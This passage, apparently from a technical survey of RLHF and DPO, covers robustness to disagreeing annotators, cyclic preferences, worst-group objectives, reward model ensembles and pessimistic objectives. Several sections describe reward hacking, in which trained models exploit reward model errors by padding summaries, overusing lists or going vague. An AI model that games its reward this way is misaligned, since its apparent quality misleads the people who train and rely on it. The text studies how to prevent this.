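|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

On the reviews, the shared layer helped at every minority size. On the mathematics problems, it helped minorities of up to 10 per cent and hurt larger ones. The two groups wanted opposite styles on these problems, so the majority's labels probably pulled the shared traits in the wrong direction once the minority had enough data of its own. The MaxMin scores also fall as the minority grows from 1 to 5 per cent, which suggests that these figures vary a good deal between training runs.

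### Preferences that go in circles

Disagreement can also leave a population with no best response. If three equal groups rank three responses X > Y > Z, Y > Z > X, and Z > X > Y, then two thirds of people prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. Each person's ranking is consistent, but no reward function can score X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X.

Nash learning from human feedback does not use a reward function. It treats alignment as a game between the model and a competitor, in which each gives a response and the one that people prefer wins. The goal is a policy that no competitor beats on average. In the example, that policy gives each of the three responses a third of the time.

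Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* that a Nash policy can depend on very thin majorities. Suppose that 52 per cent of people prefer response 1 to response 2, 80 per cent prefer 2 to 3, and 80 per cent prefer 3 to 1. Without a KL penalty, the Nash policy gives responses 1 and 2 about 48 per cent of the time each. If the 52 per cent falls to 48, response 2 beats both of the others, but the original policy still gives response 1, which now loses to both, nearly half the time.

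Ahmed and colleagues therefore put an uncertainty set around the preference probabilities themselves. For a prompt with $m$ possible responses, let $\hat p_{ij}$ be the estimated probability that people prefer $i$ to $j$. The set contains all tables of probabilities $p$ with

$$\sum_{i<j} \left[ p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{\hat p_{ij}} + (1-p_{ij}) \log \frac{1-p_{ij}}{1-\hat p_{ij}} \right] \le \rho,$$

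and cyclic tables are allowed. Turning a majority of 52 per cent into a minority of 48 uses 0.003 of the radius, while reducing a majority of 80 per cent to a tie uses 0.22. The policy $\pi$ maximises its worst-case result against an adversary who chooses both the competitor $\nu$ and the preferences $p$:

$$\max_\pi\, \min_{\nu}\, \min_{p}\; \sum_{i,j} \pi_i\, \nu_j\, p_{ij} - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

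Here $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty on both players.

The exact problem is hard because the adversary chooses both a competitor and a change in preferences, and the most damaging choice of each depends on the other. For given preferences, a formula gives the most damaging competitor. But substituting that formula leaves a function that is concave in $p$, and a concave function can have many separate low points along the edge of the set. Finding the lowest is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

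Ahmed and colleagues replace the fixed radius with a penalty on distance from the estimated preferences. The penalty has weight $\gamma$ and adds $\gamma$ times the difference between the left side of the constraint and $\rho$ to the objective. The game now has four players: the policy and $\gamma$ are chosen to raise the value, and the competitor and the preferences are chosen to lower it. In the exact problem $\gamma$ can depend on the competitor, but in the approximation it is set before the competitor is chosen. This gives the adversary an advantage, so the approximate value never exceeds the exact one, apart from a small allowance for keeping probabilities away from 0 and 1. All four players can then take small gradient steps together, and the average of their moves converges.

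The proof of convergence requires a multiplier of at least $1/(4\tau)$, and the approximation can then understate the true value by up to $\rho/(4\tau)$. With the penalty $\tau = 0.05$ that Ahmed and colleagues use in their small-scale games and a radius $\rho = 0.2$, this gap can reach 1.0, the whole range of a win rate. A further condition removes the gap, but without it the guarantee is uninformative at these settings. The experiments use variants of the algorithm, and Ahmed and colleagues state that none of the results verifies the theory.

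In 60 artificial games built around a thin majority, the ordinary Nash policy's worst-case value at a radius of 0.2 was 0.032 below the best achievable, and the robust policy's was 0.001 below. The robust policy trained at a radius of 0.4 did worse than the ordinary one when preferences moved by only 0.05 or 0.1.

A second test used continuations of film reviews and three kinds of annotator, who liked detailed, concise or balanced text. Ahmed and colleagues drew 600 populations with different proportions of the three and counted how many preferred the robust policy. The share was at least 77 per cent at every setting and reached 99 per cent for populations close to the nominal mixture. An exact Nash policy without a KL penalty could not lose under the nominal preferences, so part of this lead probably comes from how the penalty affects the two policies rather than from robustness.

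The third test used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to write summaries. Three language models not used in training compared the summaries. In five of the six combinations of judge and radius, the robust summaries won 58 to 73 per cent of the time, and the sixth was a tie. Only 1.4 per cent of response triples in the preference model used for training were cyclic, so this test provides little evidence about cycles.

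Robust Nash Alignment guards against errors in the pooled preferences and against changes in who judges, but it gives a stable minority no special protection. If annotators prefer response A to both B and C by 70 to 30, the adversary needs a radius of 0.087 to make A tie with either. At any smaller radius, and without a KL penalty, the robust policy still gives everyone A.

### What average utility can achieve

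One argument for averaging treats everyone alike, including minorities. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a study of how to estimate average utility from mixed populations, cites a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person's choices between gambles, and society's, satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility. Suppose also that society's choices treat people alike and are indifferent between options whenever every individual is. Then society must rank options by the sum of individual utilities. Someone who did not know which group they would belong to could likewise prefer A to C, because A's expected utility is 0.7 and C's is 0.6.

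Worst-group objectives break one of these axioms. A and B score equally badly under them because each leaves one group with nothing, but a coin toss between them scores higher because each group then expects 0.5. In expected utility theory, a coin toss between two equally good options cannot be better than either. Defenders of the worst-group view can answer that the coin toss is fairer and the axiom is wrong. Both sides need utilities that are comparable between people, which comparisons of responses do not provide.

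How much average utility is lost by learning from comparisons? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by distortion, a concept from the theory of voting. Distortion is the highest possible ratio between the average utility of the best policy and that of the policy which a method learns. Let utilities lie between 0 and 1, and let each person prefer response $a$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(U_a - U_b))$, where $U_a$ and $U_b$ are that person's utilities and a larger $\kappa$ means more consistent choices. The lowest distortion that any method can guarantee is

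$$\frac{\kappa}{2} \cdot \frac{e^{\kappa}+1}{e^{\kappa}-1}.$$

The bound on distortion is 1.08 at $\kappa = 1$, 2.07 at $\kappa = 4$ and 5.0 at $\kappa = 10$. It rises because comparisons give less information about utility when people choose more consistently. A choice that someone always makes shows which option they prefer, but not how strongly. Nash learning achieves this bound. Gölz and colleagues found that distortion under RLHF can grow exponentially with $\kappa$.

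Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace the exponential growth to a mismatch between the distribution that produced the compared responses and the reference model. They show that for RLHF with capped rewards, in a representative range of KL penalties, distortion grows in proportion to $\kappa B$, up to logarithmic factors, where $B$ limits the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. If the compared responses come from the reference model, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. This gives a theoretical reason for the extra round of training that Rafailov and colleagues recommend when a public dataset's responses came from another model.

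The theorem supports Oko and colleagues' description of RLHF as a decent utilitarian aligner, and it counters the charge that mixed preferences make RLHF fail on average. Chakraborty and colleagues make a different complaint, which the theorem does not address. In the example, a policy that always gives A has a distortion of exactly 1, even though the minority gets nothing.

Averaging is easier to justify when a bad answer does little harm, when users can easily ask again, or when the worst-off group is too small for a reliable estimate. The worst-group objective makes more sense if a response can seriously harm a minority whose preferences have little effect on the average, as with medical advice that is safe for most patients but dangerous for some.

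### Who counts as a group

A worst-group objective protects only the groups in its list. Suppose a developer groups annotators by region and each region has the same 70 to 30 split. A is worth 0.7 on average in every region, so the objective chooses A and the minority again gets nothing. Learning the groups from the labels, as MaxMin-RLHF does, can find such a minority, but the developer still has to choose how many groups to look for.

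Adding more groups can also lower average utility. Suppose that 1 per cent of users get nothing from A, B or C, and that a fourth response, D, gives every user a utility of 0.1. The worst-group objective now selects D, which raises utility by 0.1 for that 1 per cent but lowers the average from about 0.6 to 0.1.

Reweighting sets over single comparisons don't require a list of groups. A KL set around the data with a radius of at least $\log 10$, about 2.3, contains every group that makes up at least a tenth of the data. This protects minorities that nobody has named, but it has the same weakness to wrong labels as KL DPO.

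In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed an alternative to both the average and the minimum. They compare each group's results with the best that any single fixed policy could do for that group. The groups may overlap, but the developer must list them in advance and know which ones each user belongs to. The algorithm keeps a weight and a lottery (a set of probabilities over the possible responses) for each group. Each user gets a weighted mixture of the lotteries for that user's groups. After the user compares two responses, the algorithm updates only those groups' lotteries and weights.

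With enough data, every listed group gets the optimal distortion bound of Gölz and colleagues at the same time. The number of comparisons needed grows logarithmically with the number of groups and is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If the smallest group makes up 1 per cent of users rather than 10 per cent, the dataset must therefore be ten times as large. If the members of a group share a favourite response, the bound approaches 1, the value at which there is no loss. This favours groups defined by taste over demographic groups whose members disagree.

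Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. The learner saw one simulated comparison per person. Average distortion for the worst group was 1.08 with the new method, 1.28 with Nash learning on the whole population, and 1.12 with coffees served at random. Compared with random serving, Nash learning raised the population's average utility but lowered it for several groups. In a second test, a language model playing different personas rated six answers to a question about why the sky is blue. Worst-group distortion was 1.07 for the new method and 1.36 for Nash learning.

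Using a reserved sample, Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups partly because their preferences differed from the average, so these gains may be larger than a typical list of groups would give. Each experiment also used one fixed set of responses. The method has not yet been extended to a language model that writes its own answers to any prompt.

### Annotators with no settled preference

Noise corrections assume one true preference, and worst-group methods assume one per group. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some labels don't reflect any preference. They draw on survey research from the 1960s onwards, which found that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion and give a different answer months later. People form other judgements only when asked, and those judgements depend on the question's wording.

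In two public datasets, the same annotator sometimes gave similar items very different scores. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot responses, scores from the same person differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20 per cent of pairs of very similar items. One annotator scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a standard greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, whose annotators rate how harmful a prompt is, scores differed by at least 15 points in 36 per cent of pairs, although those pairs were less alike. One annotator gave a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm score of 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

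Ghafouri and colleagues looked at the 44 cases in PRISM where an annotator had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange. They judged that 25 reflected no preference, 14 a preference made up on the spot, and 4 a failure of the task, such as careless reading. Only one seemed to reflect a real but unsettled view. These proportions apply only to inconsistent ratings.

Annotators who answer at random are a particular problem for worst-group training. No model can bring the DPO loss for a group of them below $\log 2$, or 0.69. Groups with firm views soon have lower losses, so group robust preference optimisation would put most of its weight on the group whose answers carry no information about preferences. DPO-PRO is less affected, because repeated random answers average out near one half, and it learns almost nothing from averages near that value.

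Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency of this kind is not symmetric, which is their answer to the possible objection that richer noise models could absorb it. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select severe annotators instead of thoughtful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

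Forced comparisons can also create the appearance of conflict where people would accept either response. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge three responses to each of 107 prompts. Three people saw each prompt and rated each response separately as acceptable or not. On 79 per cent of prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by two or more judges, so choosing a single winner would have discarded a response that most judges accepted. Ratings like these could reveal a compromise such as C, which loses to A in a forced vote. But the figure is weaker evidence of shared judgement than it seems, because participants accepted 65 per cent of all responses, and accepting that share at random would have produced the same result on about 80 per cent of prompts.

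## Reward functions that may be mistaken

A reward model can be wrong even when all the annotators agree and every label is correct, because a dataset compares only a few of the responses a language model could write. The methods in this section therefore take the worst case over reward functions. Most use pessimism, scoring a response lower when its estimated reward is uncertain.

### Correct labels and wrong scores

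Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, built a toy example with eight prompts and eight responses, where exactly one response is right for each prompt. An ideal annotator compares the right response with two others picked at random, so the data don't cover the other five. The reward model trained on these perfect labels was far from the true rewards, and so was the policy that PPO learned from it. Yan and colleagues attribute this to limited data coverage and random disturbances in training.

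The same disturbances appear with real data. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings, and the models' scores for one plain answer about who created Superman varied widely.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons does not show which reward model to trust. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest models were right 71.4 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation between models of 0.8 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time.

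Optimisation makes these errors worse because it selects for them. Suppose 100 responses are equally good, and the reward model scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring response then has an average error of +2.5. With 1,000 responses, that average rises to +3.2, so the top score increases even though the quality of the response does not.

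Reinforcement learning changes which responses the model writes and can move them away from those the annotators saw. The reward model's score may then keep rising while the true reward falls, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found that their reward models' scores for the same responses increasingly diverged during RLHF, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

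### Three ways to build a set of rewards

One option is a statistical confidence region, which contains the reward functions that the data have not ruled out. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) analyses this approach. Suppose the reward is $w^\top \psi(x,y)$, where $\psi$ is a known list of features and $w$ holds their unknown weights. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference in features between the two responses in comparison $i$. The region is an ellipsoid around the fitted weights $\hat w$:

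$$\mathcal{R} = \big\{ w : (w - \hat w)^\top \Sigma\, (w - \hat w) \le \rho^2 \big\}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \delta_i \delta_i^\top.$$

If a policy changes the average features by $v$ compared with the reference model, its lowest gain in reward over the region is

$$\hat w^\top v - \rho \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}.$$

The second term penalizes uncertainty, and it is large when the policy relies on features that rarely differed between the compared responses. If only a hundredth as many comparisons vary in politeness as in length, the penalty for a given change in politeness is ten times that for an equal change in length.

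The analysis proves that maximising the fitted reward can fail where the pessimistic version succeeds. A response that won its only comparison, perhaps by luck, gets the highest score the model allows. Pessimism lowers that score because one comparison leaves the reward very uncertain. Eisenstein and colleagues object that such confidence regions cover only the uncertainty due to a finite sample of comparisons, and leave out the uncertainty in the features the network learned during pretraining.

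A more common option, according to the survey in *RewardUQ* (2026), is an ensemble. Developers train several reward models with different random seeds, and the uncertainty set is the resulting list. Yan and colleagues use a cheaper version in which five small output heads share one large network. Each head gives a mean and a standard deviation for the reward, and the mean with the smallest standard deviation serves as the nominal reward $\hat r$. If $J(\theta; r)$ is the usual RLHF objective with reward $r$, they maximise

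$$\lambda\, J(\theta; \hat r) + (1-\lambda) \min_i J(\theta; r_i),$$

where $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets how much the nominal reward counts.

Each reward model's scores include an arbitrary constant, which can distort the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a small penalty during reward model training that keeps the sum of the two scores in each comparison close to zero.

The result also depends on whether the algorithm takes the minimum for a whole policy or for each response. Suppose one reward model scores responses A and B at 1 and 0, and another scores them at 0 and 1. A policy that gives each response half the time has an expected score of 0.5 under either model. But if the algorithm takes the lower score for each response separately, as Coste, Anwar and colleagues did in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the policy scores 0. A set of reward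 functions is called rectangular if each response can take its worst score in the set independently of the others.

The third option is to choose the reward functions by hand so that they differ in a suspected error. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, call these target rewards and solve

$$\max_\theta \min_i\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r_i] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r_i] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

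Subtracting the reference model's average reward removes the arbitrary constants. A family of reward functions that is too small may contain no good approximation of the true reward, but if the family is too large, some member will penalise any departure from the reference model and the policy will learn nothing. Fisch and colleagues recommend the smallest family that contains a reasonable approximation, though developers cannot check whether their family contains one.

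Fisch and colleagues also state that, among the policies that are each optimal for a single target reward, the solution is the one closest to the reference model. This holds if the family contains every weighted average of its members, but it can fail if the family is a short list. For example, if the reference model gives A and B equally often, the policy with the best worst case under the two opposite models above is the reference model itself, which is optimal for neither target.

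### One formula for pessimism

Coste and colleagues compared three ways to turn an ensemble's scores into one reward: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three from a single worst-case problem.

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the developer gives to reward model $i$, usually the same for every member, and let $r_i$ be its score for a particular response. An adversary replaces these probabilities with others, $q_i$, and pays for the change:

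$$\tilde r = \min_q \Big\{ \sum_i q_i r_i + \beta \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i} \Big\}.$$

As in KL DPO, the worst-case weights are exponential, except that here they favour low scores instead of high losses:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{-r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{-r_j/\beta}}.$$

Taking the logarithm gives $\beta \log(q_i/p_i) = -r_i - \beta \log \sum_j p_j e^{-r_j/\beta}$. When this goes back into the problem, the rewards cancel and leave the effective reward,

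$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

If $\beta$ is very large, the adversary cannot afford to change the weights, and $\tilde r$ is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, changes become free, all the weight moves to the lowest score, and $\tilde r$ is the minimum. Between these limits, a series expansion gives

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots,$$

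where $\mu$ is the mean score, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\kappa_3$ the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is negative when a few scores are unusually low. For normally distributed scores, everything after the variance term is zero. The variance penalty is therefore exact in that case, with a coefficient of $1/(2\beta)$.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 1 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 0.6, the minimum is −1 and the variance is 0.64.

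| β | Exact effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

At $\beta = 0.5$, the adversary gives 93 per cent of the weight to the two dissenters. A dull response that every model scores at 0 then beats this one, though it would lose on the mean. At $\beta = 0.1$, the variance formula gives −2.6, which no weighting of the ten models could produce because it is far below all of their scores. At $\beta = 0.5$, the formula is less pessimistic than the exact value because it ignores how skewed the scores are.

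Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles, because a few members give poor estimates of the higher terms. With five members, even the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71 per cent.

They also use one $\beta$ to set both the adversary's costs and the KL penalty on the policy, while noting that the two need not be equal. This choice has a large effect, since a KL penalty of 0.01 would make the variance coefficient 50, whereas Coste and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.1 in some of their PPO runs.

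Pessimism is a choice made to avoid the risk of reward hacking, and the derivation does not prove it correct. Hahami and colleagues obtain a second formula, $+\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, by treating $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that a response is optimal and averaging over the uncertainty. In the example, this formula gives 0.89 at $\beta = 0.5$, so the disagreement raises the reward.

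If all ten models mistakenly give the response a score of 1, the mean and the minimum are both 1, the variance is zero, and the effective reward is 1 at every $\beta$, so every rule accepts the response.

### What ensembles fixed in 2023

Two studies in late 2023 tested ensembles of reward models on language models and reached different conclusions about how much they help. Coste and colleagues treated a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the ground truth. They used it to label pairs of responses, then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on those labels, reversing a quarter of the labels in some runs. They then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model against each ensemble and checked the results with the gold model.

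The experiments with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks one, used up to 12,500 responses per prompt. All three ensemble rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) beat a single reward model, by about 30 per cent with clean labels and up to 75 per cent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, only the mean still led to overoptimisation.

PPO was harder to control. Using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. Disagreement among ensemble members explains part of the difference. With noisy labels, the variance of their rewards grew about 2.5-fold when PPO trained on the mean, but only by about 20 per cent when it trained with the variance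 penalty.

This design favours ensembles, because the gold model is correct by definition. The small models can make random errors or lack the capacity to copy it, but they cannot learn mistakes from human annotators.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five T5 models (an older Google language model) from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. With the largest reward models, best-of-n summaries of Reddit posts beat the starting model's 85.3 per cent of the time using a single reward model, 87.3 per cent using the mean of a fine-tuning ensemble, and 90 per cent using the mean of a pretraining ensemble. Taking the minimum score generally did worse than the other rules for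 combining scores.

Under reinforcement learning, even pretraining ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found five habits that all the members rewarded:

- The assistant trained for helpfulness wrote about half its answers as lists, though only about 8 per cent of the preferred and rejected responses in its data were lists.
- The summariser of Reddit posts doubled the length of its summaries and copied twice as much text from the original.
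- A summariser trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since a vague statement is less likely to be false.

One explanation is that ensembles of reward models estimate uncertainty well near their training data but poorly far from it. If the models all learn a slight preference for lists, they extend it in the same way to unfamiliar responses, so they agree confidently even where they have little evidence.

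Adding members to the ensemble would not remove an error they all share. If each member's score is the true reward plus a shared error $b$ and an independent error with variance $s^2$, the average of $K$ members has an error of $b$ plus a random part with variance $s^2/K$, so increasing $K$ shrinks only the random part. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as $K$ grows, the policy trained with the ensemble converges to the one that is optimal for the true reward if the members are unbiased, or for the biased average if they share a bias.

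### Making errors visible again

Fisch and colleagues dealt with errors shared across an ensemble of reward models by deliberately making its members disagree. They again used Reddit summaries, with one reward model as the ground truth, and built training sets in which the longer summary won from 20 to 80 per cent of comparisons. They drew five subsets from each training set, varying how often the longer summary won, and trained a reward model on each subset.

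The policy then learns by distillation, which pushes its margin on each pair of responses towards the difference between a target model's scores for the two. With several targets, the method uses whichever is currently closest to the policy. A further penalty stops the policy from abandoning responses that the reference model gives.

The true reward favoured longer summaries, so training sets that favoured short ones were the most misleading. On those sets, the varied ensemble generally did best, and all the distillation methods beat DPO. When the training data strongly favoured long summaries, distilling from a single reward model did best. An ensemble of successive checkpoints from one reward model did not help. The variation that did help relied on knowing in advance that length was suspect.

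On ordinary helpfulness data, the ensemble made much less difference. The policy trained with it beat the starting model 65.8 per cent of the time, compared with 65.6 per cent for distillation from a single reward model and 64.2 per cent for DPO.

Another approach measures how unusual a response is, which requires no guess about the error. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to compress each response into a short list of numbers, keeping information that predicts the annotators' preferences and discarding the rest. Across four language models and 15 datasets, reward-hacked responses landed far from the starting model's responses in this compressed space. The method penalises that distance during reinforcement learning, and the paper proves that the penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in the same space.

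A response's distance from familiar ones can show that it is unusual, even when every reward model in an ensemble would approve it. But compression removes only features that don't predict preferences. If annotators chose longer answers because they were longer, length predicts their preferences, so compression keeps it.

### Is a low score safer than a high one?

Yan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the lowest of the five reward heads' scores and, in a separate run, on the highest. Training on the lowest score gave better results on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Progress was slower at first on some tasks, but training on the highest score eventually made the model worse. They suggest that a prompt usually has several good answers, so missing one does little harm, while pursuing a bad one can lead to reward hacking.

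Their mixed objective, with $\lambda$ set to 0.4, raised average accuracy by 1.0 per cent over ordinary RLHF after 200 training steps and by 2.4 per cent after 800. On some tasks, the model trained with ordinary RLHF got worse between steps 200 and 800. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so part of the gain probably comes from avoiding this decline rather than from better alignment.

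A test with random rewards supports this reading. When Yan and colleagues replaced every score with random noise, nearly all results declined. They declined most with a single random score, less with the lowest of five, and least when every reward was zero. The lowest of five random scores varies about a third less than a single one, so when a reward model is useless, pessimism helps by weakening the training signal.

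Banerjee and colleagues measured the risk that training leaves a model worse than it started. In a simulation with three possible responses, one reward estimate was much less reliable than the other two. Ordinary optimisation produced a policy worse than the starting one in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 0.15 per cent for a version that accounted for the variance of each estimate. For language models, they multiply the KL penalty on each response by the variance of its score, so the policy can move freely only where the reward estimate is reliable. For each pairing of a language model and a reward model, they trained 80 models with this method and 80 with ordinary PPO. The true rewards varied less between runs with their method.

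Their theorem on reduced risk assumes that the errors in different responses' scores are independent and average to zero, which excludes shared errors like the preference for lists. They also acknowledge that ordinary optimisation may achieve a higher reward when the reward model is accurate.

### The KL penalty as a hedge

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, used convex duality to show that penalties such as the KL term in ordinary RLHF hedge against an adversary who can change the rewards within a limited set. For one prompt, the equivalence is

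$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \min_{\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r - \Delta] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big] \le 1,$$

where $\Delta(y)$ is the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward of response $y$. The most damaging choice is $\Delta = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It lowers the reward of responses that training has made more common and raises the reward of those it has made rarer.

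If the amount $\Delta$ by which the reward model overestimates each response satisfies the constraint, the policy's true reward is at least as high as the penalised objective. For other errors, the guaranteed reward falls by $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{\Delta/\beta}]$. For example, if the errors on the reference model's responses are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the guarantee falls by $1/(2\beta)$. This is 0.5 at $\beta = 1$ but 5 at $\beta = 0.1$, so a weak penalty protects only against small errors.

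The constraint also depends on how often the reference model gives a response, not on how much evidence there is about that response's reward. Suppose the reference model writes lists 8 per cent of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1. A mistaken bonus of 0.24 for lists would make the optimal policy write them about half the time. Raising $\beta$ would reduce this effect, but it would equally discourage improvements that the reward model scores correctly. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore treat the penalty and better reward models as complementary, and their ensembles achieved higher rewards for the same KL divergence.

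### What the data must cover

DPO can also exploit gaps in the data. Fisch and colleagues analyse a dataset in which every response appears in only one comparison and the model is flexible enough to fit each comparison separately. The DPO loss then approaches its minimum as the probability of every rejected response goes to zero, as long as the chosen responses keep some probability, however small. Nearly all the probability can therefore go to text that is not in the data. The strength $\beta$ affects how fast training approaches such a solution but does not rule it out.

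Theorems about pessimism describe such gaps with a coverage coefficient,

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution that produced the compared responses. If a policy always gives a response that makes up a tenth of the data, its coefficient is 10. If that response is one in a million, the coefficient is a million, and estimating the policy's reward takes correspondingly more comparisons.

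Pessimism reduces the amount of coverage needed. Let $J$ be the true objective and $J^-$ the same objective with a pessimistic reward $r^-$ that never exceeds the true reward $r^*$. If $\hat\pi$ maximises $J^-$ and $\pi^*$ is any policy that the developer would like to match, then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) - J^-(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) - J^-(\pi^*) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^* - r^-].$$

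The first step holds because the pessimistic objective never overestimates a policy's value, and the second because $\hat\pi$ maximises that objective. The remaining error is on responses that $\pi^*$ gives, so the data need to cover only those. Without pessimism, the policy could shift towards any response whose reward is overestimated, and the guarantees for plain DPO depend on the largest coefficient over all policies.

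*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) builds this idea into the penalty with chi-squared preference optimisation. When the data come from the reference model, $C(\pi)$ is exactly one plus the chi-squared divergence of $\pi$ from that model, so penalising the divergence penalises poor coverage. The KL divergence penalises it far less. If a policy gives half its probability to a response that the reference model gives one time in a million, the KL divergence is about 6 and the chi-squared divergence is about 250,000. The method changes DPO only slightly, by adding the probability ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to its logarithm in the margin. The method's error bound then depends on the coverage of the policy it tries to match.

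The guarantee assumes that the reference model generated the responses being compared, but often it didn't. The responses in UltraFeedback, for example, came from many models, including GPT-4, and outside developers cannot obtain the probabilities GPT-4 assigns to its responses. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces PEPO, a method that does not need this assumption.

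PEPO splits the comparisons into $L$ separate parts and trains a slightly cautious version of DPO on each. The output policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of the $L$ models gives it, after correcting for the arbitrary constants. To sample from this policy, the system draws a response from one model and keeps it with a probability that depends on how close the lowest model's probability is to that model's own. If the models' probabilities differ greatly, the system may reject many responses before it keeps one. For most experiments, Barla and colleagues use a faster approximation that combines the models token by token.

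They prove that the shortfall against a policy $\pi^*$ is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)\, e^{R}\, |\mathcal{X}|\, |\mathcal{A}|^2}{N}},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors, where $R$ is the largest possible reward, $|\mathcal{X}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of prompts and responses, and $N$ is the number of comparisons. The proof treats every prompt and response as a separate entry in a table. Since the number of possible texts is astronomical, the bound says nothing useful about a real language model. With only a million prompts and a million responses, the theorem would also call for an ensemble of about 156 models to be 95 per cent certain. The theory of chi-squared preference optimisation covers more general models but needs to know the data distribution, and Barla and colleagues describe a method that avoids both limits as an open problem.

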